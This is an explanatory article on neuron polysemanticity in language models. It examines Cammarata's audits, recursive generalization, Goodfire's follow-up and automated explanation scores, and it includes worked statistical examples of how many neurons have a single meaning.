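Cammarata, quoted by Mowshowitz, lists five reasons why a neuron may lack a good explanation: bad tools, bad explanations, bad learning, recursive generalization and superposition.

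Tools can miss what a neuron's apparently unrelated responses have in common. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to have several unrelated functions, but Cammarata found that in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the text before each token.

Bad explanations of neurons are often lists of nouns. Cammarata says he can often make progress by asking how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. This rules out "cats and cars" but allows "V-shaped contours."

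Bad learning is a fault of the network itself, caused by its architecture or training data. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, and Cammarata blames the architecture.

He describes recursive generalization and superposition as near opposites, and the difference affects how researchers should work. If a network groups similar things, each of a neuron's triggers is a clue to the rest. If the grouping is arbitrary, the triggers reveal very little about each other, because many other groupings would have worked almost as well.

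Cammarata also withdraws the main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, the car detector whose output spreads over neurons that detect dogs. If the network stored the car signal among those neurons, later neurons should combine their outputs to recover it, but he says none do. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

This makes the original example much less convincing. The lack of a second published circuit is weaker evidence, since such circuits would be hard to find even if they were common. The closest case in a language model is probably the three neurons that together identify "social security", but there too nobody has shown that a later neuron combines them.

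### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata compares recursive generalization to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. His example is a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

"Riyadh" and "diy" both contain the string "iy", and "diy" stands for "do it yourself". Because the link changes from spelling to meaning, "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common. If a researcher found both among a neuron's top examples, she would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

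The idea that apparent mixtures share a common thread goes back to the 2021 study of CLIP and its neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. Cammarata had not watched neurons develop during training at the time, but he now says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

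Following the worst neurons is a demanding choice of sample, but "adjacent" is still his own judgment. The two explanations make different predictions that other researchers could check:

| | Recursive generalization | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that share a neuron | Linked by a chain of small similarities | Rarely occur together |
| Cases in between, such as "diy" | The neuron fires on them | No particular reason to fire |
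| Order in training | One trigger first, then its neighbors | No particular order |

The order in which the neuron's responses develop during training is more informative here than rare co-occurrence, which does not distinguish the explanations because "iy" and "do it yourself" seldom appear together anyway. Suppose a researcher measures the neuron's activations on "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" at three points in training. Activations of (6, 0, 0), then (7, 5, 0), then (7, 7, 6) would show that the neuron's responses spread along the chain. If she instead finds (6, 0, 0), then (7, 0, 6), then (7, 5, 6), the neuron responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", the link that is supposed to explain that response.

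### The "pr" neuron and Base64

The neuron whose Base64 triggers decoded to "pr" words is different, because all its triggers may share a property. In the account Mowshowitz quotes, translating the neuron's Bengali triggers also led back to "pr".

Base64 hides this property unusually well. It replaces each group of three characters with four others, so the same two letters look different depending on where in a group they fall:

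| Text | In Base64 | Part that encodes "pr" |
|---|---|---|
| pro | cHJv | cHJ |
| apron | YXByb24= | XBy |
| supreme | c3VwcmVtZQ== | Vwcm |

The three encoded parts share no sequence of characters, so a neuron that responds to all of them is unlikely to be matching a single string. The explanation is also easy to test. If it is correct, the neuron should fire on the Base64 form of "apron" but not on that of "acorn", which has the same length.

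Chance could also explain the pattern, since "product", "profile" and "price" are common in web addresses. If a third of ordinary addresses contained a "pr" word, ten random addresses would all contain one about once in 59,000 tries. Ten matching addresses would therefore be convincing evidence against chance, but two or three would not.

The Bengali is weaker evidence because a Bengali word can have several English translations, whereas a Base64 string decodes to exactly one text. A translator looking for "pr" could choose "price" over "cost". Spelling the Bengali phonetically in Latin letters would leave less room for choice.

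### Nanda's objection to the definition

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The "iy" neuron strongly supports his complaint that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Each item in a chain can resemble the next without the first resembling the last. The words "soup", "soap", "soak" and "sock" differ by one letter at each step, but nobody would call soup and socks one concept. If every chain counted as a single meaning, almost no neuron could be polysemantic, because enough steps can connect nearly anything to nearly anything else.

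By the usual definition, a neuron that responds strongly to both "iy" and "do it yourself" is polysemantic, and recursive generalization explains how it became so. That explanation doesn't remove the ambiguity for a researcher reading the weights, since a strong connection from this neuron could concern either spelling or home repairs.

Cammarata anticipates part of this, accepting that his counts depend on what one treats as "one thing". He doubts that this choice matters much for interpretability, and thinks it is more important to know why things share a neuron. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings.

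This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know how networks learn, but it is less helpful for predicting what a neuron will do on new text. A person who knew only that the neuron fires on "iy" and "diy" might guess "do it yourself", but also "handyman", "hardware store" and "Riyadh". The chain makes the third trigger understandable in hindsight, but not easy to predict.

Other researchers have been similarly restrained. Mowshowitz considers the essay an important update, but warns that the few interpretable neurons of 2023 and the many of 2026 are not directly comparable. He also quotes Evžen Wybitul, who observed that the most excited reactions came from OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability, while researchers in the field called the essay fine.

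### What 95% accuracy means in the follow-up

Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata), on November 10, 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP sub-networks.

The companion's claim is more modest than the essay's. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that the label can depend on what one counts as a concept. They therefore describe neurons mainly by their function. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group the cases into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's effect. This partly answers Nanda's objection, because a mode depends on connections in the network rather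 than on whether two texts seem related. But the number of modes may differ from the number of meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to V-shapes through separate units for cats and cars might have two modes even though it has a single meaning.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. They had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description. A second model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time in comparisons with random text.

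Comparing against random passages is an easy test of a neuron's description. Suppose a neuron fires on accounts of shipwrecks and its description is "ships". Random passages seldom mention ships, so the description would score very well even if the neuron doesn't fire on ferries, cruises or naval battles. Passages about those subjects would be a much harder test.

The figure also does not mean that 95% of the passages picked out by a description would make the neuron fire. Suppose that the neuron fires on 100 of 100,000 passages and that the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds:

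| | Judge predicts firing | Judge predicts silence |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Neuron is silent (99,900) | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 predicted firings would be real, or about 2%.

A neuron may have more than one meaning even if a short description accurately predicts its activations, because the description can be a list of unrelated things. For example, "academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean text" might predict the activations of the one-layer model's mixed neuron quite well.

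Tigges and colleagues ran two harder tests. In one, they ablated a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired. In the other, they used the descriptions to write text that excited the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, although a description of only the strongest trigger would also pass.

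Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the mixture-of-experts layers to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A description of a neuron's strong activations therefore covers most of what affects the average prediction, even though it omits the weak ones.

However, an average can hide rare cases, which are a large part of the reason for studying networks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to both Goodfire publications by recalling that researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. A neuron might have one clear meaning on ordinary text and a second that appears only in situations that worry safety researchers. Nanda's doubt that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of a neuron supports this concern.

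### A common thread in the output

The common thread may also be a neuron's effect on the model's output rather than the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

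This neuron activates on prompts about computer security and the Bible, and its output makes the connection obvious, since "John" is the right answer in both cases. The prompts alone do not reveal this connection, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A gated neuron could still add unrelated concepts at its two poles at different times. This complication doesn't arise for the "John" neuron because its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

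The result is also compatible with neurons having unrelated triggers, as the "John" neuron shows. The tool and the evangelist share only a name, so whether this neuron has one meaning depends on whether a shared word is enough to count as one.

### Shared words and shared meanings

Many apparent mixtures in language models could have this explanation. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa measured how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from shared words and how much from shared meanings. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have labeled the sense of each word. They then compared four kinds of sentence pair:

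| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both financial | "bank" (financial) and "bank" (of a river) |
| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and an unrelated word |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the word in question and computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of activations in each pair. If neurons respond mainly to meaning, the activations for "bank" and "lender" should be more alike than those for the two senses of "bank". If neurons respond mainly to the word, the activations for the two senses of "bank" should be more alike.

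Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the comparison in a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

Each S is the average similarity for pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. The ratio is positive if a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning.

If sharing a word adds W to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds M, and the two effects are additive, which the researchers found to be nearly true, then the ratio R is (W − M) / (W + M). The word's share of the total effect, W / (W + M), equals (1 + R) / 2. R is 0 when word and meaning contribute equally and 1 when only the word matters.

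Ait Hou and Hwa tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, BERT, Pythia and Llama-2. A shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning in all nine. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning. The ratio was 0.45, so the word accounts for about 72% of the effect.

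This probably understates the role of meaning, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "Bank" and "lender" differ in meaning as well as spelling, while two uses of "bank" are spelled the same.

It is also unclear how much the MLP neurons add to what the model receives as input. Two sentences that contain "bank" start with the same vector for that word, so some overlap is inevitable. Ait Hou and Hwa computed the ratio for these input vectors in eight of the models, got values between 0.71 and 0.89, and concluded that the neurons do not merely inherit the effect. But the neurons' ratio was higher than the input's only in the first layer, and BERT and the similar model ELECTRA were exceptions even there. In later layers it was well below the input's in every model for which they report values by layer. The simplest reading is that the overlap starts with the shared word and the model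 gradually reduces it.

### How many flagged neurons the shared words explain

Ait Hou and Hwa also applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. Among the pairs of inputs that activated the flagged neurons, about 57% shared a word rather than involving two different concepts. This figure counts pairs of inputs, so it is not the share of polysemantic neurons that are word detectors. It also applies only to words with several senses, which the researchers had deliberately collected. Ordinary text would contain far fewer pairs that share such a word.

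Their correction to the score gives a better idea of how many neurons the problem affects. They first looked for form detectors, neurons that respond consistently to one word and much less to others, without using any information about senses. They then reduced the polysemanticity score of each form detector:

adjusted score = original score − R × (average score in the layer)

For example, if R is 0.45 and the average score is 0.4, a form detector's score drops by 0.18. A score of 0.6 would fall to 0.42, which is below a cutoff of 0.5, so the neuron would no longer count as polysemantic. Neurons that aren't form detectors keep their original scores.

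The researchers report the effect of this correction only for GPT-2, where it reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and an average of 10.4% across layers. They consider these figures lower bounds because they adjusted only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word. About nine in ten flagged neurons remained polysemantic by this measure, so shared words explain a modest part of the apparent polysemanticity in GPT-2.

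Between 93% and 94% of the reclassified neurons were also insensitive to the sense of the word, which supports the correction. Insensitivity alone would not be enough, because a unit that fires on many unrelated words can also be insensitive to sense. One sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 responded about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win". Ait Hou and Hwa say that this feature encodes word form, but it fired on 47.5% of all inputs, so it does not detect any particular word.

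The ablation results are less clear than the classification results. When Ait Hou and Hwa set neurons selective for one sense to their average activations, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose on sentences with that sense by 0.55 for the first sense and 2.62 for the second. Ablating neurons insensitive to sense changed perplexity by at most 0.17. But ablating random neurons lowered it on first-sense sentences by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 increase, so only the second-sense result is clearly larger than the noise.

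### Whether the same mixtures recur

Retraining the network from different random starting weights offers a test that does not rely on human judgments of similarity. If a neuron responds to two things only because the network combined them at random, the retrained networks should usually form different combinations. They might learn the same combination if the two things share a useful property.

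In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues followed their work on sparse probing with *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations.

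The other 95% or more are not necessarily arbitrary mixtures. Two networks could divide the same concepts differently, with one neuron for all boats in one network and separate neurons for sailboats and ferries in the other. Recursive generalization might also proceed differently in different networks. A neuron for "iy" could extend towards "diy" in one network and towards "Riyadh" in another.

Recurrence would be more informative for a specific pair of triggers. Suppose each layer has 3,072 neurons, of which 20 respond to "iy" and 20 to "do it yourself". If the two groups were independent, an average of about 0.13 neurons per layer would respond to both, and a given layer would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one. The chance of finding one in the same layer of all five models would be about 3 in 100,000. A researcher would have to choose the pair before looking at the other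 models, because some of the millions of possible pairs will recur by chance.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compares nine models and finds that a pattern across whole layers recurs, but it does not show that any particular mixture appears in more than one model.

### Common threads in random triggers

A striking common thread is weak evidence if people would find one in almost any set of triggers. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata needed about five seconds to see the V-shape. That could mean the shape is obvious once someone looks for it, or that such connections are easy to find.

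The companion paper lists another example, a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and rarely to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", and Colorado has tornadoes. Either link could explain the pairing, or neither. A researcher could test whether the neuron also responds to "avocado" and "desperado", which share the ending, or to "Kansas" and "hurricane", which share the subject.

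Researchers could measure how easily judges find such threads by building artificial sets of examples, half from one neuron with a clear meaning and half from another, unrelated one. They would shuffle these among sets from real neurons that look mixed, and judges would look for a common thread in each set without knowing which kind it was.

Suppose that the judges find a thread in 90% of the real neurons. If they always recognize a genuine thread and also see one in a share f of unrelated sets, the true share of neurons with a thread is (0.9 − f) / (1 − f):

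| Threads found in artificial mixtures | Real neurons with a genuine thread |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

The same 90% could therefore mean that nearly all the neurons make sense or that none do. The annotators in the BERT study saw patterns in about 14% of random sets of sentences, but they were not trying to show that a seemingly mixed neuron had a common thread. Someone who searches for hours, or a language model instructed to find a connection, might well find one more often.

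Tigges and colleagues use a different control, comparing neurons with random directions. This helps show whether neurons are special, but the triggers of a random direction can also have something in common, as they often did in BERT. Artificial mixtures would test the judge more directly, because the researchers would know that the two halves came from different neurons.

A proposed thread should also predict new cases, and elaborate descriptions are easier to test this way. Cammarata mentions neurons that track something like "a sense of righteousness" when a bargain purchase works better than an expensive alternative. A phrase this specific could easily be fitted to a handful of examples, but it also implies that the neuron should not activate when the cheaper product breaks or when the buyer feels only relief. A vague phrase such as "positive feelings about shopping" would be harder to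 refute.

Work on sparse autoencoders shows why the network itself also needs a control. The summary scores commonly used to judge autoencoders often fail to distinguish features of a trained transformer from those of one with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. This is possibly because text already has a lot of structure, which a random network largely preserves. For example, a neuron with random weights might happen to respond strongly to the input vector for "bank". Its top examples would all contain the word, so a judge would find a clear common thread.

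Researchers could also apply the judges, descriptions and prediction tests to the neurons of such an untrained network. If a trained network's neurons scored no better, the common threads would be weak evidence about what the network had learned.

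## What fraction of neurons are polysemantic

Estimates of how many neurons in a language model have a single clear meaning range from 1.7% to about 90%. Most of these estimates count the neurons that a person or a model managed to describe, so the rest include both polysemantic neurons and neurons whose meaning nobody recognized. Some well-known figures measure something other than a share of neurons. For example, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, including patterns that overlap.

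### Ratings of SoLU neurons

*Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 study by Elhage and others at Anthropic, tested whether a different activation function would make neurons easier to interpret. If zᵢ is the weighted sum that neuron i computes from its inputs, the function is

SoLU(zᵢ) = zᵢ · e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. In a layer of three neurons, the sums (4, 1, 1) become activations of about (3.6, 0.05, 0.05), while (4, 4, 4) become (1.3, 1.3, 1.3). A neuron that is active alone keeps most of its value, but neurons that are active together weaken one another. This makes it costly for the network to spread a feature over several neurons.

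Raters read the text that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which kind of model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. About 35% of neurons met this standard in ordinary transformers, compared with about 60% in transformers that used the SoLU activation function.

The raters applied the same rule to both kinds of model, so the difference between them is fairly good evidence that the activation function matters. But 35% is not a reliable estimate of the share of neurons with one meaning. A neuron would pass even if 15% of its strongest firings had nothing to do with the rest, and would fail if its single meaning was hard to spot quickly. According to the study, SoLU may also make some features clearer by hiding others, perhaps in activations too weak for the raters to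 see.

### How the explanation score works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 instead of human raters, which allowed them to score all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. For each neuron, the researchers took the 20 excerpts that activated it most out of about 50,000. GPT-4 read these excerpts together with the activations and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

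ρ = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

The covariance in the numerator is high when s and a rise and fall together, and σ is the standard deviation. In this invented example, the neuron responds to legal terms:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "legal terms" | Predicted from "legislation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| judge | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| read | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| statute | 9 | 8 | 8 |
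| aloud | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.97** | **0.80** |

The score does not depend on the scale of the predictions. If the simulator had predicted 4 wherever it predicted 8, both correlations would be the same.

Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain very few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed a "top-and-random" score, which uses both random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. This test is usually easier. Cammarata says the 1.7% came from the project's most generous measure, presumably this one.

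A good correlation might not mean that the explanation captures what the neuron does in the network. To test this, Bills and colleagues replaced some neurons' activations with the simulated ones and measured the change in the model's output:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the average difference between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the simulated activations. D(average) is the same difference when the neuron always outputs its average activation. If D is 0.004 with the simulation and 0.010 with the average, the ablation score is 0.6. This test requires many more runs of the model, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, in case GPT-4 could predict activations from explanations that made no sense to human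 readers.

### Whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.7

The 1.7% figure refers to the 5,203 of 307,200 neurons whose explanations scored above 0.5. That score could mean either a correlation of 0.5 or half of the variance explained. The second threshold is considerably stricter. The variance explained is the square of the correlation, so explaining half of it requires a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

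According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variance, which means a correlation above about 0.71. Another result from the project supports this. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is better than about 98.5% of neurons, which leaves about 4,600 neurons above it. If the 5,203 neurons were all those with a correlation above 0.5, only about 600 would score between 0.5 and 0.718. This is implausible because most neurons score poorly and the number should fall steadily as the score rises. A threshold of 0.71 is consistent with both counts.

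OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work, reports that just over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. The average score in layer 10 was only 0.147, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

### A polysemantic neuron can score well

The score measures how well one explanation predicts a neuron's activations, which is different from how many meanings the neuron has. Suppose that a neuron fires equally strongly in three contexts, each of which makes up a small share p of all tokens, and that the explanation covers only one of them. Let a be 1 when the neuron fires and s be 1 when the simulator predicts that it fires. Then

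cov(s, a) = p − p · 3p = p(1 − 3p)

The variance of s is p(1 − p), and the variance of a is 3p(1 − 3p), so

ρ = p(1 − 3p) / √[p(1 − p) · 3p(1 − 3p)] = √[(1 − 3p) / (3(1 − p))]

When p is small, this is close to 1/√3, or 0.58. More generally, the correlation is roughly the square root of the share of firings that the explanation covers, as long as it makes no false predictions:

| Contexts in which the neuron fires | Contexts the explanation covers | Correlation | Variance explained |
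|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 100% |

A neuron with three unrelated meanings would get a perfect score if GPT-4 listed all three. A neuron with two meanings would fall almost exactly on the threshold if GPT-4 listed only one, and it would pass if that meaning accounted for slightly more than half of the neuron's firings.

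The hypothetical neuron from earlier, which responds to legal text, DNA and, more weakly, many other things, would also pass. If every snippet has the average activation of its group, the explanation "legal text" has a correlation of 0.72 with the neuron's activations over the million snippets. Adding DNA would raise the correlation only to about 0.74, so a researcher trying to improve the score would have little reason to look for it.

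An explanation can also be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and warns that the simulation method favors explanations with high recall. The choice of excerpts is one likely reason. If one in ten uses of "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would have a correlation of about √(1/10), or 0.32, on ordinary text. But a top-and-random sample might contain 50 uses of "stop" that activate the unit and only five that do not. That would raise the correlation to about √(50/55), or 0.95, even though the explanation is wrong about most uses of the word.

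*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took the explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence and tested whether each neuron fires on all text about the stated concept and on no other text. Even for the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, precision was 0.64, so 36% of the positive predictions were wrong. Intervening on the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the stated concepts. The 1.7% could therefore include neurons that do not have the single meaning given in their explanation.

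### A neuron with one meaning can score badly

Suppose a neuron fires on the last word of a city's name, such as "York" in "New York", and its explanation is "names of cities". If the simulator predicts an activation on "New" but not on "York", the correlation on this text will be slightly negative, even though a person who read the neuron's top examples could easily see what it detects.

A low score can also come from a poor explanation. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people, and scores improved when the researchers used a larger model or asked GPT-4 to revise its answer after thinking of counterexamples. OpenAI also acknowledges that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. The method also explained neurons only by the text that activates them, but a neuron that fires on periods might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help to count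 sentences.

However, weak tools do not fully explain the low scores. Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in layer 10 that GPT-4 could explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, changed the direction slightly to increase the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and repeated this. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, nearly five times the average for neurons in the same layer. GPT-4 could therefore write accurate explanations when the direction was simple enough.

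This suggests that many neurons are harder to describe than some other directions in the same layer, but the comparison favors the directions because the procedure adjusted them, and not the neurons, to fit GPT-4's predictions. The procedure could have found directions that respond to a few easy words and play no particular role in the network.

### Several descriptions for each neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each neuron several descriptions, which avoids one weakness of the explanation score. PRISM collects text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, represents the meaning of each as a vector, and groups the vectors into a fixed number of clusters. A language model then describes each cluster separately. Unlike NeuronScope, PRISM clusters the excerpts before describing them, so a second meaning is less likely to be lost in a summary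 of a mixed list.

PRISM's description score measures whether new text written to match a description of a neuron activates that neuron more than other text does. Its polysemanticity score measures how much the descriptions of one neuron differ in meaning. A neuron is a good candidate for polysemanticity if it has several very different descriptions and text written to match each one activates it.

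The number of descriptions is not an estimate of the number of meanings, because the researchers choose it in advance. The similarity of the descriptions is more informative, but an average can hide what makes a neuron mixed. Suppose that a neuron has five descriptions, that two descriptions of the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9, and that two descriptions of unrelated meanings have a similarity of 0.1:

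| Descriptions | Similar pairs | Unrelated pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five of legal text | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Four of legal text, one of DNA | 6 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Three of legal text, two of DNA | 4 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Five unrelated subjects | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |

The middle two rows could describe the same neuron, with its legal excerpts clustered differently. Another neuron with five loosely related descriptions might also average 0.58. To turn such scores into a share of polysemantic neurons, researchers would have to choose a cutoff and check it against neurons whose meanings they already know. PRISM's scores are therefore useful for ranking neurons and comparing methods, but they do not establish how many neurons are polysemantic.

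### The audit of GPT-2 XL

In 2026, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. The Hindustan Times reports that he examined a random sample of 500 neurons and estimated that about 70% have just one main meaning.

The sample is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. If it was a simple random sample, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 66% to 74%. This accounts only for the chance that the 500 neurons differ from the other 306,700. Errors of judgment could easily matter more. If 20% of neurons with several meanings looked as though they had one, an observed share of 70% would correspond to a true share of (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is outside the interval.

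A neuron with "one main meaning" can also have lesser ones. The invented legal neuron might count as one of the 70%, because legal text produces all its strongest activations. The other 30% could include neurons with two related meanings and neurons that Cammarata did not understand. By his standard, then, at most 30% of the sample is polysemantic, and possibly much less.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

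In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted neuron poles instead of neurons. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Even within this audit, the share of polysemantic poles depends on the definition. If any pole with two jobs counts, the share is 9% to 11%, which is the 7% plus the poles that are not understood. If the jobs must also be unrelated, only some of the poles that are not understood count. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the strong activations or neurons he considered were not arbitrary mixtures. This is consistent with the main audit, where 90% and 7% also add up to 97%, but not being an arbitrary mixture is a weaker standard than having a single meaning. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata defines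 a single meaning too loosely. If Nanda is right, some of the 90% would count as polysemantic too.

The result also depends on how far down a neuron's range the researcher looks. Cammarata contrasts two ways to set the limit: a percentile, such as the top 1% of activations, and a fraction of the strongest activation. The invented legal neuron, whose activation never exceeds 10, shows how much this can matter:

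| Snippets the researcher reads | Legal text | DNA | Unrelated things | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | One meaning |
| Above half of the maximum | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Two meanings |
| Top 3% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 | No clear meaning |

Cammarata is somewhat against using one standard for all neurons, because their natural ranges differ. This is reasonable when studying a single neuron, but it makes a count harder to repeat. Two people could examine the same poles, agree on every example, and still report different percentages because they stopped at different points.

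A neuron's effect on the network could provide a less arbitrary limit. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in the related model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

### Converting poles to neurons

If 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons with one job at each pole is probably lower, because both poles have to qualify. If the two poles of a neuron are independent, the share is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For 100 neurons, which have 200 poles, there would be 20 poles without one main job:

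| How the 20 poles are distributed | Neurons with one job at each pole |
|---|---|
| In pairs, both on the same neuron | 90 |
| Independently | 81 |
| Never two on the same neuron | 80 |

The conversion therefore lowers the figure by no more than ten percentage points. But a neuron's two poles may have unrelated functions. If only half of the 81% had related poles, about 40% of neurons would have a single meaning as a whole. Cammarata's percentages do not include how often the two poles are related, so they do not show how many whole neurons are monosemantic.

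GPT-2 XL largely avoids this problem. Its neurons have no separate gate, and their activation function never goes below about −0.17, so their strong activations are all positive.

### Which estimates can be compared

The table includes the main estimates for language models and two earlier ones for vision models. "Clear" means the neuron met the study's own standard for having a single meaning.

| Study | Model | Unit and sample | Judge | Criterion | Result |
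|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | Image classifier | Neurons in one layer | Researchers, using logical formulas | Formula combines unrelated concepts | 31% polysemantic |
| Goh and colleagues | CLIP image encoder | 50 neurons in one layer | Researchers | Optimized images and strong activations | 76% clear, 18% polysemantic, 6% not understood |
| *Softmax Linear Units* | Ordinary and SoLU transformers | Sample of neurons | Blinded raters | One rule explains 80% of the strongest firings | 35% and 60% clear |
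| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4 | Explanation captures over half of the variance | 1.7% clear |
| PRISM | Several, including GPT-2 XL | Neurons and autoencoder features | Language model and text vectors | Differences between descriptions | Scores, but no share |
| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | Cammarata with AI tools | One main meaning | About 70% clear |
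| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, preliminary audit | Cammarata and colleagues | One main job | About 90% clear, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not understood |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sampled cases of a neuron's output | Researchers | Two unrelated concepts in the output at once | About 1% or fewer |

The last result is a share of cases rather than neurons, so it cannot be compared with the others.

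The comparison between ordinary and SoLU transformers is the cleanest in the table because only the model changed. The two figures for GPT-2 XL use the same model and unit but a different judge and criterion. In a random sample of 500 neurons, we would expect only eight or nine to pass the 2023 test, but about 350 passed in 2026. At least 340 or so therefore failed the first test and passed the second. Because the model was the same, none of this increase can come from neurons becoming clearer.

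Better tools and a looser standard could both have helped more neurons pass in 2026 than in 2023, and OpenAI's published scores for every neuron would help to separate the two effects. Researchers could take the neurons that passed only in 2026 and compare how well the old and new descriptions predict their activations on difficult new passages. If the new descriptions did much better, the low scores in 2023 would mostly be due to poor descriptions. If they did not, the audit's standard for counting a neuron as having one meaning was probably too loose.

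If Cammarata applied the same standard in both audits, they are roughly comparable, and the 70% of neurons in GPT-2 XL should be compared with about 81% in Qwen3-32B rather than 90%. The difference could be smaller or larger, because the Qwen figure is preliminary and the conversion from 90% to 81% assumes that the poles are independent.

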